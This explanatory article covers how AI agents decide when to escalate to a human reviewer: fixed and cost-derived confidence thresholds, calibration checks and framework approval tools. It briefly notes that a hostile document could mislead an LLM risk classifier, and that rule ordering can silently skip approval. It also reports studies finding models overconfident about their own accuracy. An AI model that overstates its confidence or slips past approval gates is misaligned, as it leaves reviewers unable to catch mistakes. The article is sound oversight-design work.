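# When an AI agent should ask a person: fixed confidence thresholds and learned alternatives

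## What an escalation threshold is and where agents use one

An escalation threshold is a cut-off on a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that represents the probability that an AI agent's proposed action is right. If the score is below the cut-off, the agent stops before acting and passes the decision to a person, called the reviewer. Otherwise, the agent acts alone. Some rule of this kind is hard to avoid, because asking about every action saves nobody any work, and an agent that never asks will eventually make a mistake such as emailing the wrong client.

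The simplest version is a fixed threshold, which a developer sets in advance and applies to every person and every type of decision. The alternative is a learned escalation policy, in which the developer uses data to estimate when the agent should ask. The data are usually a record of what a person approved, refused or corrected, and the policy changes as more data arrive.

An agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions through software tools on someone's behalf. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a review of permission systems, defines it similarly, as a language model combined with ordinary software that calls and executes external tools. The model itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as an order tool with a supplier, an item and a quantity. Program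 code around the model reads the request, runs it and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next step. A developer can put a person between the request and its execution.

Suppose an office has an AI assistant with two tools, one for ordering supplies and one for sending email. It works for two managers, Ana and Ben, who each review the decisions about their own work. Ana has used it for six months, mostly to reorder supplies, and has approved nearly every order it has asked her about. Ben started last week and mainly wants help with client email.

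### How the pause works

LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, has a function for this purpose, `interrupt()`. A developer can call it anywhere inside a node, which is one step of a LangGraph program. According to LangChain's documentation, the program then stops, saves the exact state of the run, and returns a message for the reviewer, such as the order with its supplier and quantity. It can wait indefinitely for a reply. The reply comes back with an identifier for the saved run and becomes the return value of `interrupt()`, so the next line of code can read an approval, a rejection or an edited order.

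After the reply, LangGraph restarts the node from its beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. If that code places an order, the order goes out twice. LangChain also advises developers to re-read prices, stock and policies after a long wait, since they may have changed while the request sat in Ana's inbox.

The restart is a particular problem for confidence thresholds. LangChain lets the pause depend on the application's own logic, such as "interrupt if the score is below 0.9". If the same node computes the score, it computes it again after Ana replies, and many scoring methods give a slightly different number each time. If the score is 0.88 the first time and 0.91 the second, the code skips the interrupt and places the order, even though Ana has just refused it. LangChain warns against skipping interrupts conditionally within a node. Computing the score in an earlier node, whose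 result the framework has already saved, avoids the problem.

Other frameworks have similar functions, and the reference list of *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) includes official documentation for them from OpenAI, Google, CrewAI and Agno. The developer decides what happens if nobody answers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) counts approval without a timeout as a design mistake, because the agent stalls whenever the reviewer is away. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default.

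### Approval, questions, refusals and blocks

An agent that fails to carry on may be doing any of four things, which discussions of "human in the loop" often run together.

An agent asking for approval has a finished proposal, such as ordering forty boxes of gloves from the usual supplier, and the person can answer yes or no. An agent asking for missing information has no proposal yet. If Ana never gave a glove size, the agent needs the size from her, and a "yes" doesn't help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sends both requests through one function in its developer toolkit but gives them different forms. An approval request includes the tool's name and inputs. The reviewer can approve it, change it first, approve it and save a rule so that matching calls skip the prompt next time, reject it with a reason, suggest an alternative, or redirect the agent entirely. A clarifying request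 contains one to four multiple-choice questions, each with two to four options. Qoder, another maker of agent software, documents the same distinction.

When a model declines, it does not propose the action, and no one is asked to decide. When an action is blocked, the model writes the tool call but the surrounding software stops it. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, its coding agent, the software enforces the permission rules, and an instruction in the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the software allows. Slides from UT Austin distinguish blocking, which concerns what the agent can touch, from approval, which concerns when it must ask.

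A user may not be able to tell whether the model refused an action or a separate guardrail blocked it. Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send a harmless email worded like a common attack on language models, and the agent refused, citing OpenAI's safety checks. They attributed this to a separate guardrail, but an outsider cannot be sure because the product is closed.

This matters to anyone who keeps a response record, the log of what one person approved, refused, corrected or interrupted. Ana's refusal of an order is evidence about what she wants, but a deny rule that stops an order is no evidence about her preferences in that case. Her answer about glove sizes supplies a fact about gloves. In Anthropic's sequence of permission checks, a deny rule and a refusal by a person both end in "blocked", so a reader can't tell them apart in a log that records only outcomes.

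### What sets off a request for approval

Write c for the confidence score of a proposed action and τ for the threshold. The fixed rule is then:

**ask if c < τ; act if c ≥ τ**

With τ at 0.9, a reorder that scores 0.88 goes to Ana and one that scores 0.93 goes straight to the supplier.

Agno's *Human routing and eval*, part of the documentation for an agent framework, gives an example of this kind of routing. An agent extracts the fields of an invoice and attaches a confidence to each. Ordinary code then sends the document to a human queue if any field is labelled "low", and otherwise writes it to the database. The cut-off is a label instead of a number, but it works the same way, and Agno leaves both the threshold and the resulting action to the developer's code. The next action, posting the invoice to the company's business system, has a separate confirmation gate. In Layerup's *Confidence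 Engine*, a scoring system for insurance underwriting, the score determines whether the software resolves the case, an underwriter reviews it, or escalation is mandatory.

Many approval gates don't use a confidence score, and a common trigger is a list of irreversible or otherwise serious actions. AWS sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk ones run while an operator gets a notice, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* puts financial transactions, data deletion and external communications in the strictest tier, which would cover both of the office assistant's tools. It also advises developers to sort actions with fixed logic. If a language model did the sorting and read the same untrusted material as the agent, a hostile document could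 lead it to mark a dangerous request as harmless.

The two ideas sometimes overlap. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* recommends its supervised mode for "medium-confidence, reversible actions" such as configuration updates. This seems to be advice for whoever assigns actions to modes, rather than a reference to a score that the software computes for each call.

A spending limit is a rule on one value in a tool call. Orders up to a set amount go through, and larger ones need a person's approval. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found rules that can distinguish such values in Google's Gemini CLI and in Intercept, a security plugin. Such rules are not always easy to write. Claude Code's parameter rules match an exact value or a wildcard pattern but cannot express "more than", so a spending limit there needs a hook, which is code the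 developer writes to run before each call.

The most general form is a set of standing rules, written in advance, that allow a class of actions, forbid it or require the agent to ask first. The order in which the software checks these rules can change whether the agent asks. Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Docker's agent software has the same three lists but checks allow before ask. Suppose a programmer allows all commands that begin with "git" and adds an ask rule for "git push", the command that sends code to a shared repository. Claude Code will ask before a push, but Docker's software will push without asking because the broader allow rule matches first. Somebody who moved Ana's rules from one product to the other could therefore stop the agent from asking her about an action without realizing it.

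Real systems combine these triggers. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for example, uses approval modes, written policies and a sandbox that limits what the agent can reach, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The office assistant might ask if the action is on the ask list, if the order exceeds the spending limit, or if c < τ, which is the only confidence threshold of the three.

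### Where the score comes from

A language model does not come with a dial for "probability that this order is right". Developers get a number in roughly four ways.

Developers can get a confidence score from token probabilities. The model generates text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. If the developer has it answer "yes" or "no" to whether an action is correct, the probability of "yes" can serve as the score. Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, say from 0 to 100, and divide by 100. They can run the same request several times and count how often the answers agree. If eight runs out of ten propose the same glove order, the score is 0.8. This is awkward for email, where ten good replies may share hardly a sentence, so something has to judge whether they mean the same thing. Or developers can train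 a separate scorer, which may be another model or a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input.

These methods can disagree. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) compares a probe with three confidence-based methods on 2,250 tasks, using a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The model had to either call a tool or answer directly. No person was involved, but the structure is the same as in escalation, with a score and a cut-off determining which of two actions to take. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe reached 88.5% accuracy with 0.582 tool calls per task. It was more accurate, with fewer calls, than the nearest settings of two other methods, one based on the first token and the other on the model's own judgement of whether it needed a tool. With a cut-off of 0.7, the probe was also more accurate, with fewer calls, than a comparable setting of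 the third method, which used the model's stated confidence. But when each method was set to make its fewest tool calls, the probe was less accurate than the others.

In the same experiment, the model's stated confidence scores had so many ties that different thresholds sometimes produced identical behaviour. If an assistant reports 0.85 or 0.95 and almost nothing in between, thresholds of 0.87 and 0.93 will almost always lead to the same decisions, so neither is meaningfully safer.

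The four numbers all lie between 0 and 1, but that doesn't make them probabilities. Someone has to check that each one is calibrated, meaning, for example, that actions that score 0.9 turn out right nine times in ten.

### How common confidence cut-offs are

Approval gates are common, but ready-made confidence thresholds appear to be rare among them. Wang and colleagues examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 can pause for approval while running. They report that most systems pause based on the agent's action, prompting on every command, when an action matches a dangerous pattern, or when the agent tries to leave its sandbox. They name confidence as the trigger for only one system, Microsoft Agent Framework.

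Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, audited the documentation of 30 AI products from 18 companies in October 2026. Of the 28 products where the question applied, 19 offer a control that requires approval before the agent acts. That figure covers approval for any reason, so some of the 19 may not use an escalation threshold. The audit did not test whether the controls work.

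The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 fit the pattern. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to grant it in advance. When these products skip a prompt, it is often because another model reviews the action instead.

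These counts probably understate the use of thresholds. Wang and colleagues' sample leans towards coding agents and general frameworks, while the clearest examples of confidence routing come from invoice processing and insurance. Developers using a framework with a conditional pause can also add a threshold in a line or two of private code, which a survey of products cannot count. Some systems may record confidence scores without using them to trigger anything. AWS, for example, suggests storing scores with past decisions so that reviewers can look them up. Still, when a current product asks for approval, the reason is probably the kind of action, unless the documentation mentions a score.

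### What a single number leaves out

Fixed rules handle differences between people poorly. Michael and Roesner give the example of a policy that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The policy is too strict for a traveller who books through a specialist agency and too loose for one who never wants the details shared. A fixed confidence threshold has the same problem in three ways.

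A fixed threshold ignores the agent's history with the person. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the assistant proposes Ana's usual toner order with a score of 0.88. It asks her, even though it also asked in each of the last two months and she said yes both times. The rule also ignores how familiar the agent is with the decision type (a class of similar decisions). In Ben's first week, the assistant drafts a reply to a client who disputes a bill, something it has never done for him. The score is 0.92, so the assistant sends the email without asking.

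The third omission is the person's tolerance for different errors. Ana hardly minds a wrong order because she can return the goods, but a careless email to a client can bother her for days. Ben knows his clients well and can fix a clumsy message with a phone call, but a wrong order leaves his team with nothing to work with.

A better score could make up for some of this. If the scorer used Ana's past approvals and the assistant's record on billing disputes, it might give the toner order 0.99 and the disputed bill 0.6, and the threshold could stay at 0.9. A better score cannot account for tolerance, because tolerance concerns how bad a mistake would be and the score only measures how likely one is. If an order and an email both had a perfectly accurate score of 0.92, Ana would want to see the email before the assistant acted, while Ben would want to see the order.

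## Deriving a threshold from the costs of errors and interruptions

To set a threshold that reflects Ana's tolerance for different mistakes, a developer has to measure two costs in the same unit. The error cost, E, is the loss when the agent acts alone and is wrong. The interruption cost, I, is the time and attention that one escalation takes from the reviewer. The unit can be money or minutes, but interruptions are often easiest. Then I is 1, and E is the number of interruptions Ana would accept to avoid one such mistake.

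### Comparing the two options

Let p be the probability that the proposed action is right. If the agent acts alone, Ana loses nothing with probability p and loses E with probability 1 − p. Her average loss over many such decisions, called the expected cost, is:

**expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × E**

If the agent asks, Ana approves a right proposal and stops a wrong one. She pays for one interruption either way:

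**expected cost of asking = I**

Asking is cheaper when I < (1 − p) × E. Dividing both sides by E and rearranging gives the rule:

**ask if p < 1 − I/E**

The right-hand side is the optimal threshold, τ*. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both changes nothing.

If a wrong order is as bad for Ana as four interruptions, τ* is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. At that probability of being right, the expected harm from acting is 0.25 × 4 = 1 interruption, the same as from asking.

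Suppose the developer has set the threshold at 0.90 and the assistant proposes a toner order with a score of 0.85. The assistant asks, which costs Ana 1 interruption. Acting would have cost 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 interruptions on average, so asking costs her 0.4 more. The table repeats this calculation for other orders, assuming the score equals p.

| Probability that the order is right | Expected cost of acting | Cost of asking | Agent's choice with a threshold of 0.90 | Avoidable loss |
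|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.2 | 1 | ask | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 1 | ask | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.8 | 1 | ask | 0.2 |
| 0.85 | 0.6 | 1 | ask | 0.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.4 | 1 | act | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 1 | act | 0 |

All of the avoidable loss comes from orders between 0.75 and 0.90. If they are spread evenly over that range, the average loss is equivalent to 0.3 interruptions for each of them. How much this matters depends on how many orders fall in the range. If half of Ana's orders do, her loss from using the wrong threshold is equivalent to 15 interruptions per hundred orders. If only one in twenty does, the loss is 1.5 per hundred, and she may never notice it.

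The same 0.90 threshold is too low for her email. If a careless message to a client is as bad as twenty interruptions, τ* is 0.95. Sending an email that scores 0.92 is on average as bad as 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 interruptions, while asking causes only one, so the assistant should ask first. With a threshold of 0.90, it sends the email without asking.

If a mistake is no worse than an interruption, τ* is zero or less and the agent should never ask. No finite error cost raises τ* to 1, so if Ana wants to approve every payment whatever the score, she needs a standing rule rather than a very high threshold.

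### Earlier versions of the rule

The rule is much older than language models. It comes from pattern recognition, where a program assigns each input to a category. C. K. Chow gave the program the option to reject an input instead of classifying it. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the formal analysis of this option to Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers. The 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimal rejection rule and related a system's error rate to its rejection rate.

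In Chow's rule, a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs some smaller amount, and the program answers only if its probability of being right is above 1 minus the rejection cost. Dividing Ana's costs by four gives an error cost of 1 and a rejection cost of 0.25, so the threshold is again 0.75. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the program only needs to know whether the probability is above the threshold. With a rejection cost of 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so the program answers whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A score can therefore be quite inaccurate far from the threshold, provided it falls on the correct side.

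Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave a more general formula, with a separate cost for each choice when the truth is one way or the other. For an agent there are four such costs, because it can act or ask, and its proposal can be right or wrong. In these terms the threshold is:

**τ\* = (A − B) / (A − B + C − D)**

Here A is the cost of acting when wrong, B of asking when wrong, C of asking when right and D of acting when right. Ana's figures are 4, 1, 1 and 0, which give a threshold of 3/4. The longer version is useful when answering a question takes more effort in one case than the other. For Ana, C might be 1 for approving a good order and B might be 2 for correcting a bad one. The threshold then falls to (4 − 2) / (4 − 2 + 1 − 0), or about 0.67, because asking is less attractive.

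Elkan also showed that error costs can vary within one type of decision. In his credit card example, a bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent transaction and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a fraudulent transaction gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. The bank should therefore approve a $100 transaction if the probability that it is legitimate is at least about 0.85, but a $1,000 transaction only if that probability is at least about 0.96. Error costs presumably vary among Ana's orders too, since ordering four thousand boxes of the wrong gloves is a more expensive mistake than ordering forty.

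Chow's and Elkan's rules assume that the system already has a decision to make, but an assistant often has to judge whether the person wants anything done at all. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing. Horvitz gave each option one value if the user wanted the service and another if the user didn't. LookOut weighted the two values by their probabilities and chose the option with the highest expected value.

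When an assistant can do nothing, ask, or act, there are usually two thresholds. Suppose an email to Ana mentions that toner is running low. An unwanted order costs her 4, a question costs 1, and failing to order toner she wanted costs 2. If p is now the probability that she wants the order, doing nothing has an expected cost of 2p, asking costs 1, and ordering costs 4 × (1 − p). The assistant should do nothing below 0.5, ask between 0.5 and 0.75, and order above 0.75. If a missed order cost only 1.2, either doing nothing or ordering would have a lower expected cost than asking at every value of p, so the assistant should never ask.

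Horvitz let these thresholds vary with context. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, so the threshold for acting should rise. A larger screen lowers the threshold, because an unwanted calendar window covers less of the user's work.

LookOut also let users type in the two thresholds directly. Horvitz remarked that a threshold chosen this way still implies a set of values, even if they are unstated. Rearranging the formula gives the implied ratio, E/I = 1/(1 − τ). A threshold of 0.90 implies that a mistake is ten times as bad as an interruption, and 0.99 implies that it is a hundred times as bad. The ratio offers a quick way to test a threshold that somebody picked because it sounded careful. If Ana would not accept ten interruptions to prevent one wrong toner order, 0.90 is too high for toner orders.

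### Putting numbers on the costs

Businesses can sometimes estimate both costs from their accounts. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, did so for content moderation, where a language model judges whether material breaks a policy and passes doubtful cases to human reviewers. They calculated the cost of a review as the reviewer's time times hourly pay, and the cost of an error as the expected loss of business from customers who leave because of undetected mistakes. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error.

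The formula gives a threshold of 0.36 for that ratio. Bachar and colleagues instead tried values from 0.35 to 0.70 on held-out data and kept whichever gave the lowest total cost. The best value was consistently close to 0.5. Testing values is sensible when the scores may not be exact probabilities, but some of the gap between 0.36 and 0.5 may come from how they added up the costs. Their total includes the cost of every error the system misses and also subtracts the same amount for every error a reviewer catches, which counts the benefit of catching an error twice. With perfectly calibrated scores, this double counting would move the best threshold from 0.36 to 0.68.

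Elkan had warned about this kind of mistake. A widely used set of German credit data assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away a good customer and 0 to turning away a bad one. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same money afterwards whichever kind of customer it refused, so the last two costs should be equal. The 1 is a profit the bank missed, measured from a different starting point. Elkan advises measuring every outcome from the position before the decision. In the moderation study, the double counting has the same effect as halving the cost ratio. Bachar and colleagues report that varying the ratio did not change which scoring methods performed best, so their comparison of methods probably stands, but their threshold is a poor one to copy.

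For a personal assistant, there may be no accounts from which to work out these costs. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) note that the cost of a rejection is hard to define when it is measured in different units from the cost of an error, such as minutes of Ana's attention and a client's goodwill. They analysed two methods that avoid this problem. A developer can set a maximum error rate for the decisions the system makes alone and let it make as many as possible within that limit. Or the developer can fix the share of decisions the system must make alone and minimise its errors on those.

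Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to a rule like Chow's, with a single cut-off on the risk of error. This is a strong argument for a fixed threshold. Ana doesn't need to put a value on interruptions. She can ask to see at most a fifth of her orders, and if the scores rank her orders correctly by risk, no other way of choosing that fifth will let fewer mistakes through.

A cut-off set to send Ana a fifth of her orders has two problems. First, many decisions may have exactly the same score, as happens when the score is a model's stated confidence. If 30% of orders score 0.85 and none score lower, a cut-off will send Ana either all of those orders or none, so the assistant would have to pick two-thirds of them at random to reach a fifth. Second, the cut-off depends on the mix of decisions. If Ana's orders become more unusual and their scores fall, the same cut-off will send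 her more than a fifth. Somebody then has to recalculate it, whereas a cut-off based on costs stays the same.

### Two theorems about the threshold

*Act or Escalate* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies this reasoning to agents built on language models. Its main worked case has a cost ratio of 4, the same as Ana's orders. The paper proves two theorems.

According to the first, if the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated, 1 − I/E is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. This follows from applying the comparison above to each decision. A lower threshold makes the agent act in some cases where asking has a lower expected cost, and a higher one makes it ask in some cases where acting does. The threshold is unique only if some decisions fall close to it. If none of Ana's orders ever scores between 0.70 and 0.80, every threshold in that gap produces the same behaviour and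 cost.

The second theorem concerns an agent whose confidence score is p + μ, where μ is a constant error. The further μ is from zero in either direction, the higher the expected cost. An overconfident assistant with μ = 0.10 and a threshold of 0.75 will place any order that has at least a 0.65 chance of being right. At 0.65, acting costs Ana 1.4 on average, against 1 for asking. An underconfident assistant with μ = −0.10 and the same threshold asks too often, because it places an order only if the chance of being right is at least 0.85.

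The proof also contains the means to work out how fast the cost rises. Let f be the share of decisions per unit of probability near the threshold. If f is roughly constant there, the extra cost per decision is about:

**½ × f × E × μ²**

Because μ is squared, doubling the bias quadruples the loss. If an error is as bad as 4 interruptions and the agent's confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across orders, a bias of 0.10 loses Ana the equivalent of 2 interruptions per hundred orders, and a bias of 0.20 loses her 8. The same expression gives the loss from setting the threshold wrong. A threshold of 0.80 instead of 0.75 loses the equivalent of half an interruption per hundred orders, and 0.90 loses 4.5. So a fixed threshold that is roughly right loses very little, unless a large share of decisions fall near it.

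A developer can correct for a known, constant bias. If the assistant is always overconfident by 0.10, a threshold of 0.85 on its score is equivalent to 0.75 on the true probability. Correction is harder when the bias varies from one decision to the next, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found in their experiments that it often does.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) gives a limit on the added cost of miscalibration. The paper is about a small model that hands work to a larger one, but the calculation is the same when the work goes to a person. If the threshold is set where acting and asking cost the same, miscalibration adds at most E times the average gap between the true probability and the estimate. For Ana's orders, an average gap of 0.05 adds at most 0.2 of an interruption per decision. This is a worst case, since a wrong estimate does no harm unless it falls on the wrong side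 of the threshold.

### What has to hold for one number to be right

The derivation depends on five assumptions, and in practice each of them can fail.

- The scores are calibrated. If a score of 0.85 means a 95% chance of being right for toner orders and a 60% chance for billing disputes, a single cut-off will be too strict for the first or too loose for the second.
- There is one error cost, and the developer knows it. If mistakes differ in cost between decisions or between people, one threshold will produce too many questions about the cheap mistakes and too few about the expensive ones.
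- An interruption always costs the same. If a question costs Ana three times as much during a client meeting, the threshold for her orders should drop from 0.75 to 0.25 until the meeting ends.
- The reviewer is always correct. If Ana's answer is right only with probability q, asking removes only part of the risk, and Shaikh's version of the threshold becomes q − I/E, which is 0.65 for a reviewer who is right nine times in ten.
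- Decisions do not affect one another. If several agents wait for answers from the same person, each question can delay the others, and Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask*, prove that no ranking of questions worked out separately for each agent is always optimal.

The last assumption can fail even with one agent and one task. Before asking Ana about a glove order, the assistant could look up last month's invoice, which might settle the matter with little effort. The basic formula leaves out the value of waiting for such evidence. Shaikh simulated a 40-step task in which each step had a low cost and revealed a little more about whether the agent would succeed. The best threshold was between 0.02 and 0.08 for nearly the whole task and jumped to 0.75 only at the last step, when there was nothing more to learn. A rule that compared escalating at once with finishing alone,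 and ignored what the next step might reveal, handed over 62% of tasks at the first step. It got 93.4% of answers correct at an average cost of 0.129, against 96.0% at 0.111 for the best policy. The simulation satisfies the theory's assumptions by design, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real agents, but an agent that can easily check something will often do better to check before it asks.

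Some of these failures, such as a constant bias or a reviewer with a known error rate, move the threshold but still allow one fixed value. Others call for several values. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field that grew out of Chow's work, observes that a single threshold assumes the score is equally accurate and equally calibrated everywhere. The survey calls this assumption strict but credits the single threshold with being simple and transparent. Separate thresholds help if accuracy or error costs vary, but they require more computation and more data. Getting enough data may be the main obstacle for an assistant with few users. Ben has perhaps a dozen decisions of any one type on record, and a threshold estimated from so few could easily be further from the right value than the 0.90 it replaces.

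## Checking confidence scores for each type of decision

Even a well-chosen threshold works poorly if the confidence score is unreliable. A developer can check the score against past decisions.

### How to test a score

To check the scores, the developer collects past decisions with known outcomes, groups them by score, and compares each group's average score with the share that turned out right. Suppose the assistant has made 400 decisions. Of 100 that scored about 0.70, 60 were right, so the score was 0.10 too high. Of 300 that scored about 0.90, 279 were right (93%), so the score was 0.03 too low. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average size of the gap, weighted by group size, and is zero for a perfectly calibrated score. Here it is (100 × 0.10 + 300 × 0.03) / 400, or 0.0475.

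Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey with its own experiments, that the summary depends on how many groups the developer uses and where their boundaries fall, and that small samples push it upwards. Someone setting a threshold should look at each group's gap as well as the average. In this example, with a threshold of 0.75, the assistant would ask about the overconfident group anyway.

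A threshold also needs scores that separate right decisions from wrong ones, a property called discrimination. If the assistant is right 90% of the time and gives every decision a score of 0.90, its calibration is perfect, but no threshold can separate its right decisions from its wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and discrimination.

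Getting the outcomes is often harder than doing the arithmetic. Ana's replies cover only the orders the assistant asked about, which scored below the threshold. The assistant placed the others without her verdict, so the record has the least evidence about the scores at which it acts alone. Lin and colleagues advise evaluators to switch off the policy that decides when to intervene, or to correct for the selection it causes. It takes less work to send Ana a small random sample of the actions the assistant would otherwise have taken alone.

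### Why pooled data can mislead

Suppose the developer finds that 950 of 1,000 decisions with a score of 0.95 were right. The score passes the test because it exactly matches the share of right decisions, but the result is different when the developer checks the two types of decision separately.

| Decision type | Decisions | Right | Share right | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 900 | 873 | 97% | 0.02 too low |
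| Client emails | 100 | 77 | 77% | 0.18 too high |
| Both together | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | none |

Because orders outnumber emails nine to one, a small error in the scores for orders cancels a large opposite error in the scores for emails. For Ana, a careless email is as bad as twenty interruptions. If the score were accurate, the expected harm from sending one of these emails would be 0.05 × 20 = 1 interruption, the same as asking, so an assistant with a threshold of 0.95 sends it. The actual expected harm is 0.23 × 20 = 4.6 interruptions. Over the hundred emails, that adds up to 360 more interruptions' worth of harm than asking about every one.

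The standard way to fix a miscalibrated score is recalibration, which means fitting a function that converts each raw score into a better one. It cannot help here because emails and orders have the same raw score, 0.95, so any such function would give them the same new score. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, give a similar example, in which a model has a confidence of 0.8 in every answer and is right 80% of the time, but all its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. The calibration error is zero, yet anyone who looked at the questions could predict which answers would be wrong. They prove that the average squared error has three parts, which are randomness in the outcomes, information that the score leaves out, and error in converting the score to a probability, and that recalibration can reduce only the third.

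The Brier score also barely reflects the problem. It is 0.0475 for the 1,000 decisions, and giving orders a confidence score of 0.97 and emails 0.77 would lower it only to 0.0439. A developer could reasonably dismiss such a small improvement, although it would spare Ana harm equivalent to hundreds of interruptions. Dey and colleagues also found in their experiments that a lower squared error did not necessarily lead to better decisions about what to review.

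Errors at the early and late steps of a task can also cancel each other out. Lin and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, answer 300 questions that required it to search several articles. At each step, the agent estimated the probability that its final answer would be right. The calibration error over all 954 steps was 0.125, but the estimate was on average 0.166 too low at the first step and 0.320 too high at the sixth. Recalibrating on all the steps together cut the overall error to 0.028 but hardly changed the late overconfidence. An office assistant usually places the order or sends the email near the end of a task, where overconfidence would do the most harm.

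When Lin and colleagues gave the same questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, it answered more of them correctly (72% against 66%) but was overconfident at every step. Its estimates were 0.245 too high early on and 0.608 too high late, although the late figure comes from only 13 steps. In simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps, two smaller models also became more overconfident towards the end. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, had an AUROC of 0.293, so its confidence tended to be higher in the runs that failed. Recalibration reduced its calibration error to less than 0.001 by giving nearly every step the same low probability, which made the score useless for deciding when to ask a person.

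Scoring each step and multiplying the scores does not solve this problem. Lin and colleagues imagine two steps that both succeed if the same coin lands heads. The correct score for each step is 0.5, and the product is 0.25, but the whole task succeeds half the time.

Even a confidence score that seems to separate successes from failures may only be tracking something simple, such as the length of the agent's output. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent's confidence against the final outcome of recorded tasks in three simulated environments. The AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached between 0.79 and 0.86, and it beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments. In a separate experiment with a live agent, training helped the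 agent recognise which tasks it would fail, but the agent was much less able to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Most of the gain therefore came from learning which kinds of task the agent tends to fail, which a developer can also find out by keeping separate records for each kind.

### How eight models escalated without a set threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how language models escalate without a given threshold. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of four families: Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral. The models had to predict what people had done in four large sets of real records: whether a guest kept or canceled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd workers labeled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A fifth dataset, of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, served as a robustness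 check. Because of content filters, neither GPT-5 model was tested on the moral dilemmas, and GPT-5-mini was not tested on the films.

Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read a scenario and made a prediction, with one sentence of reasoning. In the second, it saw its own prediction and chose to implement it or escalate it to a person. Most scenarios included a signal, a sentence about how well a simple decision tree had predicted similar cases. For example, the tree might have found that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could then compare escalation rates at different levels of accuracy. They ran 250 scenarios in each condition, or 50 when the model used extended reasoning.

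Every model escalated less as accuracy rose, but their escalation rates started at very different levels. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%. This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for Qwen3.5-397B, 85% for Mistral Small 24B, 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, so the fitted line stayed above 50% even at perfect accuracy. Caution did not consistently rise or fall with model size, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one and the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious.

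No prompt in this part of the experiment mentioned costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. A straight line is also a rough summary, because some of the curves went up and down. But the thresholds differ enough that replacing one model with another could change how often the assistant asks Ana, even if the developer changed nothing else.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next removed the signal and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. If a model escalated 30% of the time both without a signal and with one indicating 85% accuracy, they took its self-estimate to be 85%. This method assumes that a model responds to its own estimate just as it responds to a figure in the prompt. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%.

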